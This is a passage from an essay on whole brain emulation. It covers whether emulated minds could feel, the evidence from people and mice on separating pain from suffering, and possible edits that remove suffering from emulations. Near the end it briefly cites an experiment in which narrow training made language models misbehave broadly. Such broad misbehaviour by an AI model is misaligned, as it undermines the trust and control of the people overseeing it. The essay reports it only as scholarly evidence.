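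He faces a similar choice about metabolism. If it matters because of how it affects signalling, modellers can include those effects. If real metabolism matters in its own right, it could determine what a creature feels without affecting anything it says or does, which raises Chalmers's question about Joe again. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's paper, says it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious things could be made of. But every creature that clearly feels is alive, and no one has shown that a non-living thing can feel.

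### Mandelbaum's doubts about the usual level of detail

Even if functionalism is true, an emulation might copy the wrong functions. Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a connectome probably wouldn't be enough to reproduce a mind. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin, which can switch a whole circuit on or off and which affect every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans*. Drugs can make people calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing their connectome.

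Mandelbaum also presents Ned Block's argument that no functional theory of consciousness is adequate. In a classic experiment, people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then picks out one row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can still name only three or four letters in total. They seem to have seen all twelve, so experience apparently contains more than a person can report. Block takes this as evidence against theories that a conscious state is one available for reasoning and speech, and for a theory that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology.

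That argument is weaker against emulation than against those theories. An emulation copies all the modelled activity in the visual system, including activity that never leads to a report. If experience of the unreported letters depends on how those neurons interact, the emulation has that experience too.

Mandelbaum thinks the evidence leaves a choice between the biological theory and a functionalism in which the important functions lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. The second option would make emulation possible in principle but harder to achieve. If emulations had to copy every molecule, he thinks they would be out of reach even in the medium to long term.

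Robin Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that two of the paper's three key claims were true but long known, and the third was false. The point about connectomes was familiar, since most participants in the 2007 workshop already thought wiring alone wouldn't be enough. Mandelbaum's criticism is more serious for anyone who hopes to start with a connectome and a few simple rules.

He also doubts that emulations would do any work. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might want nothing, and perhaps believe nothing either. It would then be just a large calculator, and nobody would know how to motivate it.

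This argument conflates two kinds of failure. A model that left out dopamine might well sit idle, and its owners would notice. But if a model reproduced all the brain's signalling and lacked only feeling, its virtual hands would still type, because the same signals would reach them. It would do the same work whether or not we called this wanting. So an emulation that worked normally would give its owners good evidence that they had copied the brain's mechanisms of motivation, but no direct evidence about whether it felt anything.

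### Birch on emulated animals

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes a way to act while such disagreements last. Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. It must show a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify what might harm the creature and design precautions. Something can be a candidate even if it isn't probably sentient, as long as sentience is a realistic possibility on a reasonable, evidence-based view.

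The next step is to choose precautions in proportion to the risk. This involves values as well as evidence, so Birch doesn't want scientists to decide alone. He proposes panels of ordinary citizens, who would hear from experts and judge whether a precaution was adequate, necessary and consistent with how society treats similar risks.

Birch argues that if an animal is a sentience candidate, an emulation that reproduces its brain mechanisms and shows the same relevant behaviour should count as one too. Anders Sandberg had earlier proposed a similar precautionary rule for emulation research. Birch counts insects among the candidates, so a good enough emulation of a fly would qualify. The 2024 fly model by Shiu and colleagues probably doesn't, since it is inactive unless stimulated and can't learn. An emulated mouse that avoided places where it had been hurt and gave up food to escape pain would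 be a clear candidate.

Birch is more cautious about the behaviour of language models. They learn from huge amounts of human writing about feelings, so they can produce the signs of sentience by imitation. An emulated mouse would protect an injured paw because its copied circuits produced that behaviour, so the behaviour is better evidence that those circuits work as they do in a mouse. The evidence would be weaker if the team had filled gaps in the emulation with a network trained to imitate mice.

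Because technology can move faster than regulation, Birch wants rules that go further than current systems would justify. He also suggests licences for companies whose work might create artificial sentience candidates. A convinced biological naturalist could object that this burdens researchers to protect things that can't be harmed. Birch answers that policy shouldn't depend on one side of a reasonable dispute being right. His approach is persuasive when the precautions are easy, such as not simulating injuries that an experiment doesn't need. It gives less guidance when they are demanding, because "realistic possibility" covers a wide range of probabilities.

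### Putting weights on the views

Someone unsure which view is right can give each one a probability, then add up the probabilities of the views on which a particular emulation would feel something. The weights in this table are only an illustration, and for simplicity each view implies either yes or no.

| View | Weight | Ordinary chips, no detailed chemistry | Ordinary chips, with chemistry | Brain-like hardware, with chemistry |
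|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, neurons and synapses are enough | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functionalism, finer chemistry is needed | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| Searle's view or biological naturalism | 35% | No | No | No |
| **Chance that the emulation feels** | | **30%** | **50%** | **65%** |

The figures in the last column may be too low, because both Searle and Seth allow that a sufficiently brain-like machine might be conscious. The totals matter less than how they change. Improving the emulation's chemistry or hardware raises the chance of feeling, even if its behaviour hardly changes. Anyone who puts the chance that a detailed emulation on ordinary chips would feel anything below 10% must also give functionalism as a whole less than a 10% chance of being true.

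If a million identical copies of an emulation run on the same kind of computer in the same painful situation, either all of them suffer or none do. A 10% chance of feeling therefore means a 10% chance that they all suffer and a 90% chance that none do, not that about 100,000 of them suffer.

With emulations, the main uncertainty is whether they feel anything, and there is much less doubt about what they would feel. On Chalmers's view, an accurate emulation of a woman with back pain would feel the same pain just as strongly. A designed AI, by contrast, might have feelings that nobody could guess from its behaviour.

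Experiments could change how much weight some of these arguments deserve. If emulated mice behaved normally for months without any model of metabolism, the claim that brain function can't be separated from staying alive would lose support. If every model failed until it included metabolism and hundreds of signalling chemicals, Mandelbaum's doubts would look well founded, and Seth's would look somewhat stronger. Neither result would show directly whether the mice felt anything.

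Experiments on people can test theories of consciousness that make predictions about human brains. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment with 256 participants that supporters of two rival theories, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, had helped design. Global workspace theory says that a state is conscious when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning, speech and action, so it allows that an emulated brain could be conscious. The experiment's results matched some predictions of each theory but contradicted important predictions of both.

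Integrated information theory also makes the more distinctive prediction that disabling silent neurons can change an experience, because it changes what those neurons could have done. Confirming this would be strong evidence against functionalists who think only actual activity matters. But if no neuron fires differently, the person can't say anything different, so an experimenter would struggle to find out whether the experience had changed.

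Chalmers's switch has the same problem. He expects that a volunteer who tried it would report a constant shade of red and become more convinced that organisation determines experience. A sceptic could fairly discount that report, since the volunteer would give it whether or not the colours had changed.

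## What is known about removing pain from people and animals

Any claim that someone could edit suffering out of an emulated mind must be based on what researchers know about removing it from living brains. They know most about pain, which has a sensory side and an affective side. The sensory side is where the pain is, how strong it is, and whether it feels sharp, dull or burning. The affective side is how bad the pain feels, which is what makes it a kind of suffering. Injuries, drugs and experiments can change the two sides separately.

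Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, collects evidence that the sensory side of pain and its unpleasantness depend on different parts of the brain. After damage to the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, one patient felt something vaguely unpleasant but couldn't say where it was or what it was like. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain, said they still felt pain but no longer found it unpleasant. Many patients who take morphine similarly say the pain is still there but they mind it less. Shriver argues that anyone who counts the sensory side as suffering has to contradict what these patients say.

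### People born with little or no pain

Some people never feel pain from injuries because they have mutations in both copies of the gene SCN9A. The gene codes for part of Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into the nerve cells that detect injury. The channel boosts small electrical changes until they are large enough to make the nerve fire. According to *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, people without the channel may still feel touch and sense where their limbs are. Many can't smell anything, because the nerves in the nose use the same channel.

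People born unable to feel pain injure themselves badly. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* explains that broken bones and bruises can build up because nobody notices them. Children with a related condition, who also can't sweat, may repeatedly bite their own mouths and fingers, and they tend to die younger.

The mutation seems to leave the brain able to feel pain. *Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman with SCN9A pain insensitivity who injured her corneas and tongue as a child and had burns and minor fractures. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily calls pain and that resemble pain from nerve damage. This is only one case, but it suggests that someone who has never felt pain from an injury can still feel pain. A fault in the nerves that detect injury also gives no reason to expect less grief or fear.

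Jo Cameron's case is more relevant to suffering in general, because she feels very little anxiety as well as very little pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her without naming her. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful afterwards, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol once the anaesthetic had worn off. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced her hip, which had degenerated severely without hurting. During her recovery from the hip replacement, she rated her pain at zero out of ten every time except once, when she rated it one.

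Cameron has a common genetic variant that makes an enzyme called FAAH less active. She also has a rare deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters near the FAAH gene, which removes part of a stretch the team named FAAH-OUT. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron's blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four people the team compared her with, and roughly three times as much of two related chemicals. Her son has the deletion without the variant and is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally.

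She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and says she never panics and stayed calm during a recent road accident. But she has often cut and burned herself, sometimes noticing a burn only when she smelled it, and she broke her wrist without feeling it. She also forgets words mid-sentence and misplaces her keys.

Her case is the best human evidence that one change in body chemistry might reduce pain and distress together, although she might have been cheerful anyway. Mouse studies support the link, since weakening FAAH reduces pain and anxiety in mice and also harms their short-term memory. However, Habib and colleagues cite one FAAH-blocking drug that failed to relieve pain from arthritic knees and another that caused an acute neurological disorder. Having too little FAAH from birth may have effects that blocking it in an adult doesn't.

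### Feeling pain without minding it

In 1928 the physicians Schilder and Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones anywhere on her body but hardly reacted when they pricked, struck or pinched her. They called her condition pain asymbolia. She also had trouble with language and injured herself. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases of pain asymbolia.

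A 1988 study by Berthier and colleagues described six stroke patients who responded abnormally to pain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* recounts that they didn't pull away from painful stimuli, and either showed no emotion or reacted inappropriately. They also ignored threatening gestures, and five of the six ignored spoken threats. They seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to protect themselves. The strokes had therefore taken away some of the patients' fear, or at least their sense that danger concerned them, as well as the unpleasantness of pain.

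The neurologist Norman Geschwind had proposed that such cases occur when damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, cuts off the areas that register touch from those that produce emotion. The evidence for this is thin. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage in the six stroke patients often spread beyond the insula, and that no later study has found asymbolia after insula damage. The paper's own patient had extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain, yet still experienced the emotional side of pain. If that patient is typical, removing these three regions is unlikely to abolish the unpleasantness of pain.

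*Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience. An Interoceptive Active Inference Account* instead proposes that asymbolic patients feel detached from their pain, as if it weren't theirs. On this view, asymbolia changes how patients relate to their own bodies, which would explain why they also ignore threats. It would also make asymbolia a poor model for an edit that removed only suffering.

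### Surgery on the anterior cingulate

Surgeons sometimes relieve pain by destroying a small part of the anterior cingulate, an operation called a cingulotomy. *The cingulum*, a review of 24 articles on the operation, describes it as a last resort.

Cingulotomy's results are less dramatic than the phrase "I feel it but I don't mind" suggests. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* describes 22 patients. Of the 15 with cancer, 67% reported significant or meaningful relief after one month, 58% after three months and 50% after six. Some must have died or dropped out by three months, because 58% of 15 isn't a whole number. Of the seven patients with other kinds of pain, five had relief after a year and two had none. *Radiofrequency Cingulotomy as a Treatment for Incoercible Pain* reports that patients had less pain and took fewer drugs six months after surgery.

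The operation can affect more than pain. Foltz and White reported in 1962 that their pain patients' anxiety or depression had improved too, according to *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders*. But the anterior cingulate also seems to help people shift their attention and notice their mistakes, so damaging it could impair both abilities. Shriver mentions that animal mothers stopped responding to the cries of their young after experimenters destroyed the region.

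### Silencing the unpleasantness in mice

In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) found a way to silence only the pain-responsive neurons in the basolateral amygdala of mice, whereas surgery that burns away tissue destroys every neuron in it. The basolateral amygdala is part of a region best known for its role in fear.

Researchers first fixed tiny microscopes to the heads of nine mice and filmed neurons lighting up when hot water, cold liquid or a pin was applied to a paw. About 24% of the active neurons responded to at least one of these. Many of these neurons also responded to unpleasant things that don't injure, such as a bitter taste or a loud noise, but about 6% of all the neurons responded only to pain.

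The team then pricked the paws of other mice, which they had engineered so that neurons active during the prick would start making an artificial receptor. A drug that acts on this receptor silences only those neurons. The table shows how the drug affected the mice.

| Test | What it is meant to measure | Effect of silencing the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling the paw away | Detection and reflexes | None |
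| Attending to the paw, trying to escape | Unpleasantness | Clear reduction |
| An hour on a track with painfully hot and cold ends | Learned avoidance | More visits to the painful ends, and longer ones |
| A raised maze with exposed arms | Anxiety | None |
| Drinking sugar water | Reward | No impairment |

Silencing the neurons also worked on lasting pain. Mice with a damaged sciatic nerve find even a light touch aversive. Six weeks after the injury, silencing them didn't change how readily these mice pulled a paw away, but the mice attended to the paw much less and made fewer attempts to escape. They became almost indifferent between a comfortable floor and one cooled to 10°C.

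The mice can't report how the pin felt, so the drug may have made the pain less unpleasant, or it may have left the pain just as bad but stopped the mice from acting on it. Their normal results for anxiety and sugar show that they weren't simply sedated, but don't distinguish between these two possibilities. Corder and colleagues point to rare patients with damage to the same part of the amygdala who notice painful stimuli without finding them unpleasant, which supports the first possibility. However, the patient who had lost much of the amygdala, insula and cingulate still minded pain, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that interpretation.

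Even on the first interpretation, the mice lost some protection, since they lingered in places hot or cold enough to hurt them, though their anxiety did not change.

In other experiments, the effect on pain depended on which connections were stimulated. *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models* reports that stimulating neurons running from the basolateral amygdala to the prefrontal cortex made animals more sensitive to pain, whereas stimulating those running to the anterior cingulate made pain less aversive.

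Corder has since helped to develop a gene therapy for pain. Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) explains that the team filmed neurons in mice to learn how morphine eases pain, then trained an AI system to estimate a mouse's pain from its natural behaviour. They used the results to design a therapy that acts as an "off switch" for pain in the brain. It gave lasting relief and apparently did not affect normal sensation or the reward system. This account is a press release from the inventors' university, and some of the inventors have applied for a patent. No one has yet tried the therapy in people.

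In *Thalamic CGRP neurons define a spinothalamic pathway for affective pain*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the emotional side of pain to a set of neurons in the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. The Salk Institute (2025), where much of the work took place, suggests that treatments for fibromyalgia and migraine could target these neurons.

Some recent work suggests that researchers may be able to remove chronic pain while keeping the kind that protects against injury. *Deconstruction of a spino-brain-spinal cord circuit drives chronic mechanical pain* describes a loop of neurons that runs from the spinal cord up through the brain and back down. Silencing the loop at any point abolished the extra sensitivity that follows a nerve injury, and injured mice went back to responding normally to touch. The loop did not affect how sensitive healthy mice were.

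The sensory and emotional sides of pain can't always be separated as cleanly as they were in the amygdala. In *Electroacupuncture Relieves Neuropathic Pain by Suppressing ACC Pyramidal Activity via mGluR5 Inhibition*, silencing neurons in the anterior cingulate made mice with nerve injuries, but not healthy mice, slower to pull their paws away, which is supposed to be a sign of the sensory side. *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain* describes a prefrontal circuit that affects both sides. Silencing its neurons made male mice more sensitive to pressure and heat, so switching them off to reduce suffering would probably increase it.

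### Shriver's proposal for livestock

Shriver uses his evidence about the two sides of pain to argue that farmers should breed animals that don't mind it. He would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat, or to grow meat in a laboratory. But he doubts that vegetarianism will end factory farming soon, because meat consumption in the United States rose from 190 pounds per person in 1975 to 222 pounds in 2007. If intensive farming continues, he argues, it would be better to farm animals that suffer less.

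He relied on two kinds of genetically altered mice. One kind lacked two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, that help strengthen connections in the anterior cingulate after an injury. These mice reacted normally to a hot plate, but licked a paw much less in the hours after an injection of formalin, an irritant. The licking returned when the experimenters injected the cingulate with a chemical that made up for the missing enzymes. The other kind lacked a small protein called P311 and had normal sensitivity to heat and pressure, but didn't learn to avoid a place where they had received formalin.

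The first experiment concerns only lasting pain, as Shriver acknowledges. The second relies on mice avoiding a place, which takes memory, so a mouse that suffered and then forgot where would behave the same way. Shriver doesn't discuss this weakness. Neither experiment shows how the same change would affect a pig.

According to Kazez's *Knock Out Meat* (2009), the philosopher Peter Singer gave Shriver's proposal tepid support and the biologist Marc Bekoff opposed it. Kazez notes that animals without pain would be likely to injure themselves. *Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009) argues in reply that an injury an animal can't feel does it no harm, because an animal's well-being consists only of how it feels. But a cow that breaks a leg painlessly may still go hungry if it can't walk to its food. Shriver answers that his animals would keep their immediate reactions to injury,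 though he accepts that they might be worse at learning what to avoid and that farmers might have to pay for extra precautions.

Shriver also worries that people would treat such animals more carelessly or cruelly. Kazez, in *Knock Out Meat Continued*, thinks he should worry more. She argues that workers who believe an animal feels less pain will handle it more roughly, which could bring back some of the suffering that the engineering removed.

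Derbyshire (2009), in *Why we shouldn't create pain-free animals*, objects that the proposal to create such animals exaggerates how similar animals are to humans. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog cites a survey in which vegetarians and animal advocates also strongly opposed creating pain-free animals for laboratories.

Faunalytics' *Pain-Free Animals* criticizes the proposal for treating animal suffering as purely physical, which may be the most important objection to it. Shriver does consider emotional suffering, noting that the anterior cingulate plays some part in anxiety, depression and the pain of separation, so reducing its activity might relieve those too. If it didn't, his animals would remain frightened and miserable, and he says that later genetic changes could then make their lives worse. The 1962 surgical patients give some support to the idea that these other kinds of suffering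 would be relieved, but Corder's mice remained as anxious as before, which suggests that an edit precise enough to affect only pain will leave them in place.

### Depression, fear and grief

Researchers know much less about suffering that doesn't begin with an injury. They can study pain by pricking an animal's paw and tracing the signal through the nervous system, but they have no equivalent starting point for grief. Even the low mood and anxiety that often accompany chronic pain are not fully understood. *Recent progress in chronic pain-related negative emotions and cognitive dysfunction*, a review of the neural circuits involved, says that one promising pathway's influence on these emotions needs further investigation.

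Several recent experiments suggest that pain and low mood depend partly on different pathways. Researchers injured a nerve in mice, which made the animals more sensitive and sometimes made them behave as if depressed. They then switched off individual pathways.

- In *The medial orbitofrontal cortex mediates neuropathic pain and anxiodepressive-like behaviors*, silencing a pathway from the frontal cortex to the thalamus reduced sensitivity to pressure and heat but had no effect on signs of anxiety or depression.
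- In *Distinct nucleus accumbens neural pathways underlie separate behavioral features of chronic pain*, the team likewise found separate pathways for pain and for the depression that accompanies it, this time starting from a region involved in reward.
- In *Two parallel lateral hypothalamic GABAergic projections differentially modulate pain and anxiety*, silencing a pathway from the hypothalamus to the brainstem reduced sensitivity and left anxiety unchanged. The mice also showed no clear preference for the place where researchers had silenced it, as one would expect if they had felt much better there.
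- *Excitatory projections from the nucleus reuniens to the medial prefrontal cortex* describes a pathway that affects both pain and signs of depression, so the separation isn't complete.

The measures of depression in these experiments are crude. Researchers hang a mouse by its tail or put it in water and time how long it stays still. A mouse that stops struggling may have despaired, or it may be saving its energy. Researchers also test whether the mouse still prefers sugar water to plain water, which shows something about pleasure but little about misery.

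Fear is easier to study, because experimenters can provoke it and animals react to it visibly. But an animal might freeze or avoid an open space without feeling much. The human evidence comes from unusual cases. The asymbolic patients who ignored threats had damaged brains and couldn't protect themselves. Cameron doesn't panic, but nobody knows how much of that is due to FAAH. Habib and colleagues cite a study in which people and mice with the common FAAH variant could still be afraid, but were less anxious and learned more quickly that something they had feared was no longer dangerous.

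Grief may be the hardest kind of suffering to remove without side effects, because it depends on caring about someone. Shriver mentions dairy cows that show distress when farmers take their calves away, and a theory that the brain's response to separation evolved from its pain system. If that theory is right, one edit might reduce both pain and grief. But the animal mothers with a damaged cingulate also ignored young that needed them, so a cow with the same damage might stop grieving for her calf only because she had stopped caring about it.

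Treatment for these conditions is also less dependable than an anaesthetic, which stops surgical pain for a few hours. Antidepressants, talking therapies and brain stimulation each help only some people with depression, and doctors can't yet tell from a brain scan which treatment a patient needs. An anaesthetist finds out within minutes whether a nerve block has worked, but a patient on a new antidepressant usually waits weeks, and if the depression lifts, it may have done so without the drug.

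## Whether suffering could be edited out of an emulated mind

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, has suggested giving emulated animals "virtual painkillers". In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says these might work far better than real ones: "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that he has also suggested building emulations without pain systems. If either idea works, a laboratory could study an emulated mouse without hurting it, and a company could run an em that never felt physical pain.

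As Ars Technica points out, this assumes that pain is the only source of suffering. An em might also be lonely or afraid, and its operators would have to make other kinds of edits to change that.

### Why software might be easier to change than a brain

The operator of an emulated mind could simulate morphine's effects in only the cells where it relieves pain. A doctor can't choose which cells the drug reaches, so it also slows breathing and causes constipation by acting on the same receptors in other parts of the body.

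The operator could also read or change the state of any model neuron or synapse, because the computer stores these states as numbers. She could save the em before an edit and restore it if the edit went wrong. She could also start two identical copies, edit one and give both the same work, so that any difference between them would come from the edit. A drug trial can't make so exact a comparison, because no two patients are the same. Once she found an edit that worked, she could apply it to every copy of that em.

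The philosopher David Pearce wants to go further than painkillers. In his 1995 online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in people and other animals. Their feelings would still rise and fall with events, but only within the pleasant range. Touching a hot stove would never feel bad, but it would feel less good than not touching it, so people would still pull their hands away.

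Pearce wrote this about living creatures, and he doubts that an emulation on an ordinary computer would feel anything. A conscious mind combines sights, sounds and emotions into one experience, and he thinks a digital computer can't do this, however accurately it copies a brain. If he is right, an emulation has no suffering to remove. But someone who thinks emulations can feel could still adopt his proposal.

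### Four ways to treat an anxious em

The possible edits fall into four kinds, which differ in how much the operator has to know and how much suffering they would leave.

| Edit | What the operator needs to know | Suffering it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Removing painful input | Which incoming signals cause pain | Fear, grief, low mood, and pain that starts in the brain |
| Changing neuromodulator settings | How each chemical acts over seconds and over weeks | Whatever doesn't depend on those chemicals |
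| Silencing identified cells | Which neurons produce a feeling, and what else they do | Every feeling that other neurons produce |
| Redesigning valence | What makes any experience feel bad | Possibly none |

Consider an em who works as an accountant and has been anxious since her teens. She dreads making mistakes, gets tension headaches, and lies awake worrying that her employer will delete her.

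Removing painful input would be the easiest edit. Anatomists already know which nerves carry most pain signals, and the accountant's body is virtual, so her operator could stop its neck muscles from sending them. Her headaches would probably go away. Blocking the signals from a pounding heart and a tight stomach might also make her anxiety a little easier to bear, but she would still dread mistakes and fear deletion.

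A change to her neuromodulators might reduce the anxiety itself. The operator could try to copy the chemistry of Jo Cameron, who feels very little pain or anxiety and whose body breaks down the chemical anandamide unusually slowly. In software, this might mean lowering the rate at which one enzyme works. The model would need to include that enzyme, anandamide, the receptors anandamide acts on, and the slow changes in the brain that follow. Cameron has had this chemistry since birth, and nobody knows whether the same change would calm an adult. If it did, the accountant might worry less about everything, including things that deserve worry, and she could still be miserable about her situation.

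The operator could instead find the neurons that produce the accountant's dread and switch them off, much as Corder's team did with pain neurons in mice. The operator would record her whole brain during a worried evening and a calm one, then look for neurons that were active only when she was worried. But the brain has 86 billion neurons, so a test that wrongly picks out one in a thousand would pick out 86 million by mistake. More recordings would eliminate most of these chance errors, but would still leave neurons that are active whenever she worries because they help her pay attention or remember a deadline. To identify those, the operator would have to silence small groups of neurons and see what else changed. Corder's mice remained anxious after losing much of their reaction to pain, and the accountant might similarly lose her anxiety and still be able to grieve.

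Redesigning valence would mean changing how good or bad her experiences feel in general, as Pearce's proposal requires. If a bad feeling is a kind of command, the operator has to find and weaken that command. If the feeling represents something as bad for her, the operator has to change how her brain evaluates things. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the felt intensity of pleasant and unpleasant experiences varies along a single dimension. If it doesn't, the operator will need more than one setting to control both her headaches and her dread.

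Another possible target is the accountant's model of herself. According to *The problem of artificial suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that a system can suffer only if it is conscious and also experiences itself as a self. Removing that model might therefore leave experiences without anyone who suffers from them. But she probably needs it to plan her week and keep her promises to clients. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) argues instead that consciousness alone is liable to bring suffering. If that is right, no edit that leaves her conscious can guarantee that she won't suffer.

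### Copying a mind without understanding it

The edits that could remove the most suffering also require the most knowledge of how the brain works, and emulation is attractive largely because it requires so little. Sandberg's *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) describes emulation as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it", so a team could copy every synapse correctly without knowing which ones contribute to suffering. This conflicts with Ars Technica's suggestion that anyone who knows enough to create a digital brain that can suffer should also know enough to bypass its pain centres.

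Access to every number in a system can do little to explain it. Developers have that access to language models and still mostly can't explain how they work. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think it would be hard to prevent one psychological state in an emulation while leaving the rest of its mind intact. They compare this to changing a language model's behavior in only one narrow area, and cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which narrow training made language models misbehave much more broadly.

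People can sometimes relieve suffering without understanding it. Doctors used morphine for well over a century before anyone found the receptors it acts on. Similarly, an operator who can't explain anxiety might try thousands of settings in an emulation and find one that makes the emulated mind less anxious.

Robin Hanson expects roughly this, since he assumes that operators will be able to make only simple changes to ems' minds. They might be able to reduce the accountant's anxiety modestly, but not to build a new system of valence. Hanson's assumption also limits the harm that employers could do, because they couldn't easily remove a mind's ability to object without redesigning it. The assumption becomes less plausible the longer researchers have ems to experiment on.

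Early ems might not allow even a simple chemical edit. Most current brain models leave out nearly all neuromodulation, and a model without serotonin has no serotonin setting to change. Linssen and Koene include ion concentrations, receptor densities and chemical tags on proteins in a brain's state, and describe a trade-off between an emulation's performance and the cost of collecting its data and running it. A company that only wants an em to keep accurate accounts has little reason to pay for chemistry the work doesn't need. Its engineers might still discover that making all the neurons fire a little less readily keeps the em calm. But no drug does exactly this to a living person, so no living person could tell them how it feels.

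Missing chemistry could also cause suffering the original person never had. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Metzinger warns that the first conscious machines would have all kinds of defects and would experience them. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to look after. If the accountant's distress came from a fault in the model, treatments that work on living people might not help her.

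### Whether an em needs to feel bad

Even a successful edit could do harm if bad feelings are useful. People who can't feel pain often hurt themselves badly, and Corder's mice spent longer on painfully hot and cold floors. An em in a virtual world needs less of this protection, because its operator can make its body impossible to injure. Anxiety may be harder to do without. The accountant checks her figures twice because she dreads mistakes, and without that dread she might check only once.

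On Pearce's view, she would need only differences between feelings, and none of the feelings would have to be bad. Suppose her feelings range from −10 to +10, and she always chooses the option with the best average result. Her operator raises every feeling by the same amount *c*, so a feeling of *v* becomes *v* + *c*. For any two options A and B,

average(*v*<sub>A</sub> + *c*) − average(*v*<sub>B</sub> + *c*) = average(*v*<sub>A</sub>) − average(*v*<sub>B</sub>)

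The difference between the options doesn't change, so she makes the same choices as before. If *c* is 12, she never feels worse than +2.

An operator could also weaken an emulated person's bad feelings without changing her good ones, but this would change what she does. Suppose skipping a check gives her an even chance of a pleasant free evening (+4) or a serious mistake (−6), while doing the check feels neutral (0).

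| Edit | Average if she skips the check | If she does the check | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4 − 6) ÷ 2 = −1 | 0 | Do it |
| Raise every feeling by 12 | (16 + 6) ÷ 2 = 11 | 12 | Do it |
| Shrink bad feelings to a tenth | (4 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.7 | 0 | Skip it |

Shrinking an emulated mind's bad feelings makes it careless, because mistakes no longer bother it enough to give up a free evening to avoid them. Raising all its feelings by the same amount avoids this problem, but it changes any choice about whether to go on existing, since a mind that has ended has no feelings to raise. If an hour's work feels like −2, a short-lived copy might be glad to stop. After the edit, the same hour feels like +10, and the copy would rather continue.

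Real brains probably don't choose by simple averages, either. A bad feeling interrupts whatever a person is doing and can be hard to forget, and nobody knows whether a slightly less pleasant feeling would be as effective. Cameron is cheerful but often cuts and burns herself. This is only weak evidence against Pearce's proposal, because she may hurt herself because she has too little feeling of any kind, while his proposal would keep the signal and change only how it feels.

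Some bad feelings may also be replaceable. If the accountant's worry is useful only because it makes her check her figures, ordinary software could check them for her. The discomfort of having treated a colleague badly may be harder to replace, since it seems to be part of caring about the colleague.

### Testing an edit

Suppose the operator thinks she has found an edit that will end the accountant's anxiety. She could test it by saving the accountant's current state, starting two copies from it and editing one. Over the next week, she would compare how well the copies worked and slept, and whether both still learned from their mistakes.

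She would also ask them how they felt. Sandberg told Live Science that asking a human emulation whether it is conscious or in pain would start to give philosophically relevant information. He doesn't think reasoning alone can settle whether software suffers.

The edited copy's answer could be misleading. If the edit had only cut the link between her dread and her speech, she would say she felt fine but be as frightened as before. The operator could look for other evidence, such as whether each copy would give up an hour of free time to avoid a hostile client. If the edited copy did so as readily as the unedited copy, she would probably still mind the client just as much. The operator could also check whether the edited copy still showed the brain activity that accompanies anxiety in living people.

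A further test would be to undo the edit after a week, keep the copy's memories of that week, and ask her what it was like. If the edit had only stopped her from reporting dread, she should remember feeling it. This test could also fail, because the edit might have stopped her from remembering dread without stopping her from feeling it.

Testing could itself cause a lot of suffering. The unedited copy stays anxious all week, and a bad edit might make the other copy worse. If the operator tried a thousand versions of the edit for one subjective week each, the copies would live through about 19 years in total, mostly with edits that didn't work. She would also need to know whether the edit still worked in hard times. To test it against grief, she might have to convince a copy that someone it loved had died.

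A week might not be long enough either, since moods can take weeks to change. At $87,500 an hour, a plausible price for an early emulation, testing one copy for six subjective weeks (1,008 hours) would cost about $88 million. If the price fell to 78 cents an hour, it would cost less than $800. Trial and error would therefore become affordable only once emulations were cheap, and by then employers might already be running large numbers of unedited ones.

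Researchers would also have to decide what to do with copies damaged by a failed edit. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. He warns that this could leave researchers with many emulation "patients".

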